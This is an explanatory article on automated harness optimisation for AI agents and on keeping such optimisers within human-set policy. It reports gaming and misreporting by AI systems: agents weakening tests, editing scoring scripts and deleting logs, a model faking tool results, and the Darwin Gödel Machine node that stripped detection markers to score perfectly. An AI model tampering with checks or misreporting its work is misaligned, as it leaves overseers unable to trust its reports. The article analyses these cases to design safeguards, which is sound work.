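# Keeping automated optimisation of AI systems within human-set policy

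## How AI systems are optimised automatically

In automated optimisation, software improves an AI system by trial and error. A program changes part of the system, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, measures the result, and keeps the change if the result improved. Most current work concerns agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps to finish a job such as fixing a software bug. Engineers used to tune agents by hand, reading records of failed runs, adjusting an instruction or a tool, and trying again. By early 2026 language models had become good enough at reading and writing code to take over much of that work, and several research groups have since built systems that rewrite nearly everything in an agent except the model.

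### The harness

These systems rewrite the harness, which is everything around a language model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and control code. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article for software developers, gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness".

A coding agent that works for an online shop's software team might have a harness made up of four files and a short program that connects them. The prompt file holds standing instructions, such as to run the tests before finishing. The shell tool runs commands that the model writes and returns the output as text. Before the tool runs a command, a permission check compares it with a list, then allows it, blocks it, or holds it until a team member approves. The fourth file contains the code that logs each command with its result and the time. The connecting program, or control code,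 sends the prompt and the history so far to the model, receives a command, passes it through the check and the tool, and adds the output to the history. It repeats these steps until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit.

The model only turns text into more text. It receives only the parts of the shop's code that the harness puts into its input, and it can act only through the shell tool. Editing one of the files can therefore change what the agent does without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. For example, if somebody cuts the shell tool's output to its first 2,000 characters, the model will miss the error message at the end of a long test run and will probably guess at the cause.

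Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, traced a real change of this sort in a system that answers questions by searching a collection of passages. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query, and the model never reached the passage about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. A revised harness searched for the name just found. The same model reached the passage in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

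The harness can have a large effect on overall scores. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with two harnesses on part of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line jobs with automatic tests. The model scored 0.241 out of 1 with a small, deliberately untuned harness and 0.607 with an existing open-source one. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites another benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model, which moved them by 29.4. These figures depend on which harnesses and models the benchmark included, so they don't establish a general rule.

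### One round of the search

The optimiser is a program, often a language model, that proposes changes to an AI system to raise the system's score. A candidate is a changed version that the optimiser has proposed but nobody has yet adopted. The evaluator produces the score, and can be a set of tests, a formula, or a language model acting as judge.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, combined these parts into a system that several later studies have re-run or measured themselves against. They hold the model fixed and look for the harness H with the highest expected score:

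H* = arg max_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of what the agent did on that task under harness H, and r is the evaluator's score for that record.

The search begins with one or more existing harnesses. The system runs each one on a search set, the tasks that the researchers set aside for comparing candidates. For the shop's agent, the search set might be fifty old bug reports, and the evaluator might be the tests that each repair has to pass. Every run produces a score and a trace, the full record of prompts, model outputs, commands and results. Meta-Harness stores both in a folder with that harness's source code. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens (word fragments) of this material.

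The optimiser then reads the folders. In Meta-Harness, the optimiser is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. The folders hold far more text than the model can take in at once, so it looks things up with ordinary search commands. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round. It guesses why tasks failed and writes a new harness as a Python file. Access to the traces matters a good deal. In a text classification experiment, the median candidate reached 34.6 per cent accuracy when the optimiser saw only code and scores, 34.9 per cent when it also saw summaries, and 50.0 per cent when it could read the raw traces.

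A test that takes seconds first checks whether a new candidate's code loads and can handle a few examples. Candidates that pass then run on the whole search set, and a program separate from the optimiser scores them.

The next step is the acceptance gate, a check that a candidate must pass before it replaces the current version. Meta-Harness has hardly any gate during the search. It stores every working candidate as material for the next round, and at the end it returns those that no other candidate beats on all measures together, such as accuracy and the amount of text the model must read. *HERO* (2026), whose experiments include a re-run of Meta-Harness, applied a simpler rule. It took the highest-scoring candidate, or kept the original harness if no candidate beat it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each edit separately. Its optimiser must record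 which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, and the next round's results determine whether the edit stays. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, and the optimiser had predicted only 11 per cent of the breakages that its edits caused.

A candidate that passes such a gate is still some way from release, which is the decision to put it into real use. These experiments end with a benchmark score.

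A typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. According to the log of one shorter run, on Terminal-Bench 2, the starting harness solved 64.4 per cent of the tasks. The first two candidates each combined a sensible repair to the code with new prompt text about cleaning up, and they scored 58.9 and 57.8 per cent. In the third round, the optimiser attributed the drop in its notes to the shared prompt text, which had led the agent to delete things it still needed. Further attempts to repair how the agent finishes a job or waits for output also lowered the score. The seventh candidate left those parts unchanged and added roughly 80 lines of code to list the installed languages, tools and files before the model's first turn. It scored best in the run.

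### How large the gains are

Lee and colleagues report results in three areas.

| Task | Comparison | Meta-Harness | Separate cases for search and final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% (ACE, a hand-designed harness) | 48.6% | Yes |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 34.1% (no retrieved examples) | 38.8% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA, hand-designed) | 76.4% | No |
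| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% (Goose, hand-designed) | 37.6% | No |

In classification, the new harness also added less context than ACE, 11,400 tokens compared with 50,800. Most of the improvement came from one dataset, which tests the prediction of criminal charges from case descriptions. Accuracy on it rose from 29 to 45 per cent, but on a chemistry dataset the new harness did slightly worse than ACE. In mathematics, the search produced a program that picks solved problems to show the model as examples. The program improved the results of all five models, four of which were not used in the search, but it beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points.

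The last column of the table covers the held-out set, which contains test cases that the optimiser never sees and that nobody uses to choose between candidates. Without one, a high score may only mean that the search has fitted itself to the tasks used for scoring. Lee and colleagues had held-out cases for classification and mathematics. On Terminal-Bench 2 they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, because the benchmark is small and expensive to run, and they checked the resulting code for traces of specific tasks. The coding result is therefore the weakest of the three, and it beats the best hand-designed comparisons in the table by only about two points. Another hand-designed harness has a higher published score with Opus 4.6, 81.8 per cent, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the harness's public code.

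Ursekar and colleagues use a stricter arrangement with three groups of tasks. The optimiser sees full traces for the development tasks but only an average score for the validation tasks, and it must name its final candidate before the test tasks are used. In 115 of 162 runs, the final candidate's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. Some of the gap may come from differences between the validation and test tasks, but the best validation score from a search clearly tends to overstate performance.

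Other researchers have tested whether automatic search is worthwhile. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared it with letting the agent try each task five times. They used three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2. Without access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2 per cent, an automatically searched harness 67.4, and five attempts, with the model choosing among its own answers, 72.3. With the tests available to pick out a correct attempt, repeated attempts reached 82.0 per cent and the searched harness 69.7. The study used Lin and colleagues' search method with one component switched off and a budget of five rounds, so the results do not directly evaluate Meta-Harness. On long computer games, where the feedback is richer, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts.

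Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness and examined what kind of improvement it brings. On the criminal-charges dataset, with a smaller model, the new harness raised single-attempt accuracy by 25 points, but the advantage shrank to 3 points when the model had 64 attempts per case. The new harness solved 49 of the 53 cases that the old one had solved at least once, plus 7 others. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliable performance on cases the model could already solve sometimes. That is still useful to a firm that runs its agent once per job.

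### What the optimiser can change

The edit surface is the parts of the system that the optimiser can change. The parts it cannot change form the fixed kernel. People choose which parts belong to each when they set up a search, and their choices can vary widely.

The narrowest edit surface is a prompt. A somewhat wider one includes configuration switches, which set how many steps the agent may take, whether it uses a memory, and which of several ready-made tools it has. A search over these switches can only combine options that an engineer has already written. If the edit surface includes harness code, the optimiser can write new options, as Meta-Harness did with its list of installed tools. The model's weights are outside the harness and change through training. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) changes both the weights and the harness by training a fairly small model to solve tasks and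 to edit its own harness. The conference version of *Meta-Harness* borrows a term from training to describe harness search, calling it "post-training" the agent system. Harness search still differs from training in practice, because an engineer can read a changed line of code but cannot read a changed weight in the same way.

The range of things that automated optimisers can edit has grown quickly. *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *HarnessFlow* (2026) trace this growth from prompt optimisers such as OPRO and TextGrad, which date from 2024 or a little before. In OPRO, a language model sees earlier instructions with their scores and writes better ones, while TextGrad passes written criticism back through a chain of model calls. By 2025, ADAS was searching over whole agent designs written as code, AFlow was searching over workflows, and SICA was editing its own implementation. Among the 2026 systems,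 HARBOR searches configurations, while Meta-Harness and Lin and colleagues' Agentic Harness Engineering optimise the whole harness.

Lin and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their optimiser may change. It can edit seven types of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), written skills, the settings of helper agents, and long-term memory. It can read but not edit the records of past runs, the program that writes the traces, the evaluator and the model's settings. If it could edit these, it could swap in a stronger model or switch off the evaluator. The latter would be a crude case of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator without doing the task better.

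### Where an organisation's rules sit

Policy here means the rules that people with authority over a system set about what it may do and how it may change. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a model's way of choosing actions.) Suppose the online shop has three such rules for its coding agent. The agent may not spend more than £50 without approval, delete logs, or read customer data outside its task.

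The spending rule would be a few lines in the permission check that recognise commands for renting a server or buying a service, compare the price with the limit, and hold the command until somebody approves it. An optimiser that finds many tasks stuck at this point could raise the limit or exempt a command. The rule about logs might be a blocked command in the same file, but it also depends on the code that writes the log. A candidate that records only every tenth command deletes nothing but leaves the team little to read. The rule about customer data is harder to write in code because what counts as outside the task varies between bug reports. The password that the shell tool uses for the database can enforce part of this rule by opening only some tables. The rest is probably a sentence in the prompt, and a rewrite that shortens the prompt could drop it.

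Commercial and open-source agents have a similar layout. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides the harness into layers, with permission rules and approval steps in one, the scope of access that passwords and keys give in another, and record-keeping in a third. Organisations mostly add their own rules through hooks, small scripts that run before or after each use of a tool. These hooks would count as middleware in Lin and colleagues' scheme, and their optimiser may edit middleware.

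An organisation may treat a rule as a hard constraint, meaning that no gain in score can make up for breaking it. The formula that Meta-Harness maximises has no separate term for hard constraints. If r records only whether the tests pass, a candidate that spends £500 to repair the bug scores the same as one that repairs it for nothing.

Whether the optimiser can edit a rule depends on how people have set up the search. Meta-Harness gives its optimiser a written instruction about which files it may modify. In the benchmark of Ursekar and colleagues, the optimiser can write only to the agent's harness, whatever its instructions. The shop's four files are all part of the harness. If they are in one folder that the optimiser can write to, then the prompt, the shell tool, the permission check and the logging code are all on the edit surface, and so are the three rules.

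## Why a search for higher scores needs limits it cannot change

With the online shop's three rules on the edit surface, a change to any of them needs only to raise the score. The case for moving such rules out of the optimiser's reach has four premises:

1. A score omits some of what people require.
2. Search favours candidates that gain where the score and people's intentions part.
3. In a harness, the controls are themselves editable.
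4. Deciding what may be traded for performance belongs to whoever answers for the system.

The premise about responsibility is a moral and legal judgement. Experiments and mathematics can support or weaken the others.

### What a score leaves out

An evaluator reduces a long record of behaviour to one or two numbers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as lossy compression, in which many different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer can give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one. An untuned agent may rarely hit on behaviour that the evaluator misjudges, but a search that keeps whatever scores best will move towards such behaviour if a shortcut is easier than real improvement. The survey presents this as a hypothesis that fits many experiments, and it doesn't prove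 that every score fails in this way.

Some flaws in a score do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so picking the highest is safe. An omission becomes dangerous when a candidate can gain from it. The shop's agent could, since skipping an approval or keeping a shorter log saves steps. Optimisers have already done similar things. A coding agent removed the markers used to check it, and a prompt optimiser copied words its judge scored highly.

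### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what people want, from a proxy, which the search maximises. Let J(b) be the expected total reward of a behaviour b. The proxy is hackable if there are two behaviours b and b′ for which

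J_proxy(b) < J_proxy(b′) and J_true(b) > J_true(b′)

A search that moves from b to b′ raises its score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because the robot cannot increase it by switching to a plan that leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen.

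Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the search can choose among all randomised behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. For a finite list of distinct behaviours, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The definition is also strict, because one wrongly ordered pair of behaviours makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely a search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

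A harness search compares a finite number of candidates, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply to it. There may be a harmless score for the sixty candidates in a typical run, but the team would need to know the true reward to recognise it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people have to prevent hacking by limiting either the set of possible behaviours or the optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which counts behaviour as hacking only if optimisation leaves it with a lower true reward than some baseline. The shop's natural baseline would be the harness it already uses.

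Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They adapt an economic model in which employees neglect the work that their employer cannot measure. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluator measures only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluator, and that its effort is finite and has diminishing returns. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

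- measured quality: a·r + (1 − a)·w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − a)·w

Here w is how much people value the quality, r is how much the evaluator rewards it, and a is the evaluator's influence on the agent, between 0 and 1. Unmeasured qualities therefore never get more effort than people would want, and normally get less. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluator measures one of them at its true value, and a is one half. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent gives 80 per cent of its effort to the measured quality, although people would want an even split.

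A further axiom covers tools, which interact in pairs. The number of interactions worth checking therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and an evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a shrinking share of them.

Much of this conclusion comes from the weighted sum, which assumes from the start that the evaluator influences the agent. Wang and Huang exclude agents that ignore evaluation. They also exclude evaluators that measure everything, which they think are possible in formal verification. Their result also predicts neglect, a milder failure than breaking a rule. They conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go on to degrade the evaluator itself.

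Wahi's comparison gives little support for a general rule that changing prompts and code is safer than training weights, even though people can read changes to prompts and code. It compares training the weights, picking the highest-scoring of several outputs, and rewriting a prompt that the system keeps. Wahi proves that limiting how far behaviour moves from its starting point limits the error in the score, provided that the error has a known ceiling at each distance. If one method can reach every behaviour that another can, its worst possible error is at least as large. Neither assumption holds automatically for real systems. A one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of edits does not limit how far behaviour moves.

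Wahi illustrates this with a calculation over five possible outputs, without running a language model. In one version, the score overrates rare, poor outputs. Picking the highest-scoring sample raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 at first, but lowers it to about 0.10 as the number of samples grows. A deliberately restricted stand-in for prompt editing ends higher, at 0.60. In the other version, the score overrates the most common output, and the restricted method ends at 0.04. Limiting what a search can edit protects the system only if those edits cannot produce the damaging behaviour.

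### Controls written as code

In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide a harness into four editable parts, one of which checks the agent's work before the agent stops. They review several studies of agents that could alter the controls on them. Agents with write access weakened the assertions in tests, suppressed error codes and edited scoring scripts. Audits found that commercial coding agents could delete their own logs. In another study, a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks on later, clean tasks.

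Open access doesn't always lead to cheating. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let a model edit any part of the harness it was running in. A script and other agents searched the evaluation records for cheating, and Xu reports no confirmed case. However, the design had a fixed kernel. Xu added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished, and a separate interface that the agent couldn't edit ran and recorded its commands. Xu also acknowledges that an agent with this much freedom may remove safety restrictions, and advises keeping safeguards outside the harness.

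The premise about editable controls is thus true of many harnesses because of how people build them, but people can build them differently. Lin and colleagues, for example, made the evaluator read-only.

### Penalties and constraints

If the trouble is that the score omits the rules, the obvious repair is to add them. Let U(H) be the share of tasks on which harness H succeeds and V(H) the share on which it breaks a rule. A penalty formulation subtracts violations from the score, with a weight λ:

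maximise U(H) − λ·V(H) over all H

A constraint formulation leaves the score alone and restricts the choice:

maximise U(H) over permitted H only

Suppose that candidate A succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks with no violations, while candidate B succeeds on 86 per cent and breaks a rule on 0.5 per cent. If violations carry a penalty weight λ, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.86 − 0.005λ, so B wins when λ is below 12. Over 1,000 tasks, B completes 60 more than A and breaks a rule on 5, so a weight of 12 treats each violation as equal to twelve completed tasks. If the shop's team sets the weight at 10, it has in effect agreed that ten extra bug repairs make up for one leaked customer address, though its members probably wouldn't describe their choice that way.

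Raising the weight to 13 eliminates B, but a candidate with 82 per cent success and violations on 0.1 per cent would still score 0.807 and beat A. With any finite weight, a given gain in success outweighs a low enough violation rate. Under the constraint, A beats both candidates.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements when training neural networks, because sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Their example is minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than 0.5. The best permitted value of x is π/6, but any weight below 1 leads to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to 0, which is much stricter than necessary. In a small classification experiment, they tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced the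 required level. A method that adjusts the weight during training produced it with 15 of 20 settings.

These examples rely on gradients, which a search over harness code doesn't have, so the numbers don't apply here, but the point about accountability does. Other people can check, report and contest a stated limit, and they can see when someone relaxes it, whereas a weight doesn't specify a level, and lowering it looks like routine tuning.

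This is also the best support here for leaving trade-offs to whoever is responsible for the system. Responsibility alone doesn't require constraints, since a manager who knowingly chose a weight of 12 would also have made a decision. But the manager would not know what violation rate the search would settle on, and the optimiser cannot explain that rate to a customer or a regulator. Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences, which for the shop might include speed. How constraints and penalties compare in practice is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested this for secure code generation, a case discussed below.

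### Tested limits and structural limits

How well a constraint works depends on the method used to decide which harnesses are permitted. The shop could test each candidate harness and reject any that overspends. It could also give the agent a payment card with a £50 limit, which no candidate can exceed, whatever its code does.

Testing often fails to catch a candidate that rarely breaks a rule. If a candidate breaks a rule on 0.5 per cent of tasks, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. If a search tries five such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 99 per cent, and about 36 out of sixty would pass. If breaking the rule helps to complete tasks, the candidates that break it will also tend to score higher, and the search will select them over candidates that follow it.

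It takes about 600 tests without a violation to exclude a violation rate of 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.995^600 is just under 0.05. That calculation holds for one candidate fixed in advance. If sixty unrelated candidates with this rate each took 600 tests, the chance that at least one passed would be about 95 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take roughly 1,400 tests per candidate. The team also has to test the card limit, but only once, and the limit doesn't weaken as the search tries more candidates.

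Even a better automatic gate cannot judge every change correctly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can run for an unlimited time and can depend on the gate's decision, no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting every other change. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

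This is a worst case, and real searches avoid it by setting time limits and testing a finite number of candidates. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then be fully accurate about behaviour within the time limit, but that this may not be enough to prevent an agent from losing abilities. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, and so score 0. An update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the score to 1 but lowers the number of tasks solved to 9. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the agent solves only 5 tasks. The gate scored every update correctly, and no candidate tried to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

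An instruction in a prompt offers less protection than either a test or a card limit. Shah and Kathrotia ran a small experiment on repairing bugs in Python projects. In one version the optimiser could only add written rules, and it began by forbidding the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a project that the search had not used, the share of runs that finished that way rose from 15 to 30 per cent. In another version the optimiser could edit code, and it wrote a check that blocked such finishes. The share fell to zero. With a stronger model, one run in 20 still finished with an empty or untested change, because the check made an exception for the agent's last turn. The optimiser wrote this check itself, so the experiment compares text with code and doesn't test a fixed kernel.

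### Four conditions of subordination

An optimiser is subordinate to policy if four conditions hold:

1. The rules lie outside the edit surface.
2. A violation vetoes a candidate, and no gain in score can offset it.
3. The optimiser neither runs nor edits the check.
4. Only an authorised person changes the rules or releases a candidate.

Keeping the rules outside what the optimiser can edit addresses the problem of editable controls. Shah and Kathrotia say that a harness which can change must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. They add that an edited harness should never gain wider access to files, networks or processes than the version before it. The shop could apply this by placing the card limit, the database password and the log store in accounts that the optimiser cannot open.

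The veto follows from the example of candidates A and B. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) likewise objects that a weighted score could let a gain in speed or accuracy offset an authorisation failure.

The optimiser must be kept separate from the compliance check even when it cannot change the rules, because it could evade them just as effectively by falsely reporting compliance. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for self-improving agents, therefore assigns the specification and the evaluation criteria to someone other than the optimiser. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the optimiser never sees the evaluation code, runs no tests and cannot apply its own edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent which both proposes and accepts updates falls into a "self-confirming loop". Hiding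 the evaluation code helps, but it becomes less effective over time because, as Moser and colleagues point out, each acceptance or rejection gives the optimiser some information about the check.

The condition about authorised people follows from both responsibility and the limits of automatic gates. Moser and colleagues' theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, so they don't rule out a role for human judgement, but they don't show that the judgement will be good either. A reviewer who approves forty candidates in an afternoon meets the condition as worded but probably does little to serve its purpose.

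An organisation can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, the shop might lock its permission check but still let the optimiser deploy new versions overnight.

### Objections

Rules can be wrong, vague or out of date, and a system that puts them beyond the optimiser's reach protects bad rules as firmly as good ones. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the rules change. Their optimisers looked for more efficient versions of programs that check permissions. One shortcut was to remember an earlier permission and check again only when a local version number changed. This was correct under the original rules and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the local number, and some of the optimised programs went on acting without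 permission. In 22 of 48 search histories, old test scores kept an unsafe program in use although the archive already held a correct one. When the researchers re-ran the current tests and updated the scores, none of the 48 was unsafe on the main tests, and 3 were unsafe on newly composed ones.

When a rule is outdated, the remedy is for someone to revise it and re-test whatever passed under the old version. Letting the optimiser rewrite the rule would help only if the score reflected the new situation, and in this experiment the stored scores didn't. Vague rules are harder to fix. If the shop uses a language model to judge which customer records fall outside a task, that model is another evaluator with blind spots.

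Limits also reduce performance. Removing harnesses from consideration can never raise the best available score, and choosing A over B gives up six points. A structural limit may lose fewer points than rejecting the candidate outright. If B's violations were all attempts to overspend, the card would decline them. Even if each of those tasks failed, B would complete 85.5 per cent of tasks with no violations, and the shop could adopt it.

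Few studies have measured how much limits reduce the gains from a search. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, a search with gates solved 40.0 per cent of held-out tasks and an unrestricted one solved 42.5 per cent, a difference of one task in 40. The harness from the gated search used about a tenth as many tokens per task. However, those gates guarded the score and the running cost, and did not enforce any organisational policy. Zhang and colleagues' results are more relevant. With full validation, the final programs in their main study were entirely correct and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting the cost of validation. If an organisation finds that a limit reduces the gains too much, it can relax the limit openly.

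People can still improve the controls, because the kernel is fixed only for the optimiser. Xu argues that choosing the editable parts in advance leaves no room for mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and that human-designed structure may become unnecessary as models get better. Optimisers do invent useful controls. Shah and Kathrotia found that many of the systems they reviewed had checks before stopping and ways of breaking out of repeated errors. With a fixed kernel, an optimiser can still propose a better permission check for a person to adopt, and it can add stricter checks of its own inside the harness.

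A stronger related point is that a limit does not reward candidates for doing more than barely complying. If safety counts towards the score, a wider safety margin can help a candidate win. The shop could reject candidates that violate the limit and reward safer behaviour among the rest.

Finally, the people who set the policy may lack the legitimacy to do so. The shop's managers could write rules that protect the company at its customers' expense, and a developer's internal rules may affect many people who had no say in them. The four conditions determine who controls the optimiser, but not who should. Giving the optimiser more freedom would not transfer power to the customers, because the same managers usually choose the score. Written limits at least give outsiders specific rules to contest, and a legislature or regulator can impose rules that the managers cannot change either. But if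 the policy is unjust, an optimiser that complies with it will contribute to the injustice.

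## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers used to check it

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own code to become a better coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names it after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. Because the optimiser and the system it improves are the same program, it matters a great deal which parts of that program it can change.

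### How the search works

The search starts with one simple agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights stay the same throughout. An archive stores this agent and its descendants, and each round has four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents with few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
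2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a benchmark task, then describes one feature that would improve the agent.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more.

The archive accepts any child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent. Low scorers are sometimes useful. The best agent in one experiment descended from two versions that did worse than their parents.

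Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. Its score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The DGM raised its scores through sensible, fairly ordinary changes. It added a way to replace a few words in a file instead of the whole file, and a step that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The improved harness also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had not used, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent on part of SWE-bench.

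The selection program and the archive's rules were part of the fixed kernel. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept them fixed to save computing power, but suggest that later versions could edit them too.

### A score for honest tool use

The researchers had noticed that when its input became very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result as text without running the tool. In one log, six database tests appear to pass, although the agent never ran them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by one of the organisations behind the project, adds that such false results became part of the agent's history. The agent then carried on as if its code had passed the tests.

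Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the DGM to fix this. They replaced the coding score with a score for avoiding hallucinated tool use and ran the search for 150 rounds. This made a safety-related property the goal of the search, as people who doubt the value of fixed limits often recommend.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. If its log for a task contained no hallucinated tool use, it could earn up to one point for that and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

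To detect hallucinated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log beside the tool's name, input and result whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates a tool call tends to copy the markers too, so the checking functions searched the text the model itself had written and counted any marker there as a sign of imitation.

This method needed both the checking functions and the markers. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, and the markers' only protection was an instruction to the agent to leave them alone.

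### Nodes 96 and 114

Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the agents in the archive nodes and number them in order of creation. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run. Its ancestors first improved their logging of tool use, which made hallucinations easier to detect. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting tool results that the model had written when no tool had run. This can keep invented results out of the history that the agent relies on later, though it doesn't stop the model from inventing them. The researchers regard node 96 as a partial solution and found no hacking in it.

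Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. The second changed how the agent recorded a tool call. The old code logged the tool's name, input and result as three entries, each with its own marker. The new code put them into one structured record without markers, and a comment in the code described this as a change of format. The model still hallucinated tool calls, but they no longer lowered the score because the checking functions had no markers to find.

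A reviewer who read this change quickly could easily have taken it for tidying. The published code doesn't show whether the model made the change to raise its score or just to make the log neater, ignoring the instruction. Either way, node 114 would become one of the most likely parents for the next round, because the selection program favours high scores.

This is a case of a hackable proxy as Skalse and colleagues define it, since node 114 scored higher than node 96 although node 96 did more to solve the problem. It is also mixed evidence about making safety a goal, because the search found a real but partial remedy, and then a version that had disabled the measurement scored higher.

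Hiding the checking functions from the agent seems to have reduced hacking but did not prevent it. Node 114 appeared even though the functions were hidden. The researchers found that hacking was more frequent when the agent could see them, but they give no figures. The experiment used only three tasks, and the paper describes one hack in detail, so we cannot tell from it how often an optimiser would do this.

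### Which safeguards worked

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it could not alter the host computer. It had limited network access and a strict time limit. These safeguards would have contained a destructive agent, but they did not prevent an agent from cheating to raise its score.

The archive's record of every code change and its parent was the safeguard that exposed node 114. Sakana AI credits this record with making the hack easy to find, and says more work is needed to stop the model from attempting such changes at all. The record can help only after a change has been made, and only if somebody reads it. Reading every change in a much longer search would take far more effort than reading two modifications.

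Most of the four conditions of subordination failed here, at least in part:

- **Rules outside the edit surface.** This failed. The rule about markers was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the code that wrote the markers was open to editing.
- **A veto for violations.** This failed too. Nothing tested whether the markers were still there, so breaking the rule cost the candidate nothing.
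- **A separate check.** The agent could not edit the checking functions, but it could edit the evidence they relied on.
- **Authorised release.** The researchers never put the agents into real use. No person had to approve a candidate before it entered the archive, however.

Enforcing a limit would have required only a small change to the design. The researchers could have moved the code that runs tools and records their use into a separate program that the agent could not edit, as Xu later did with a command interface. They could also have rejected any candidate whose log contained fewer markers than tools that had actually run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention, as an option for future research, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

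### HyperAgents and the editable improvement procedure

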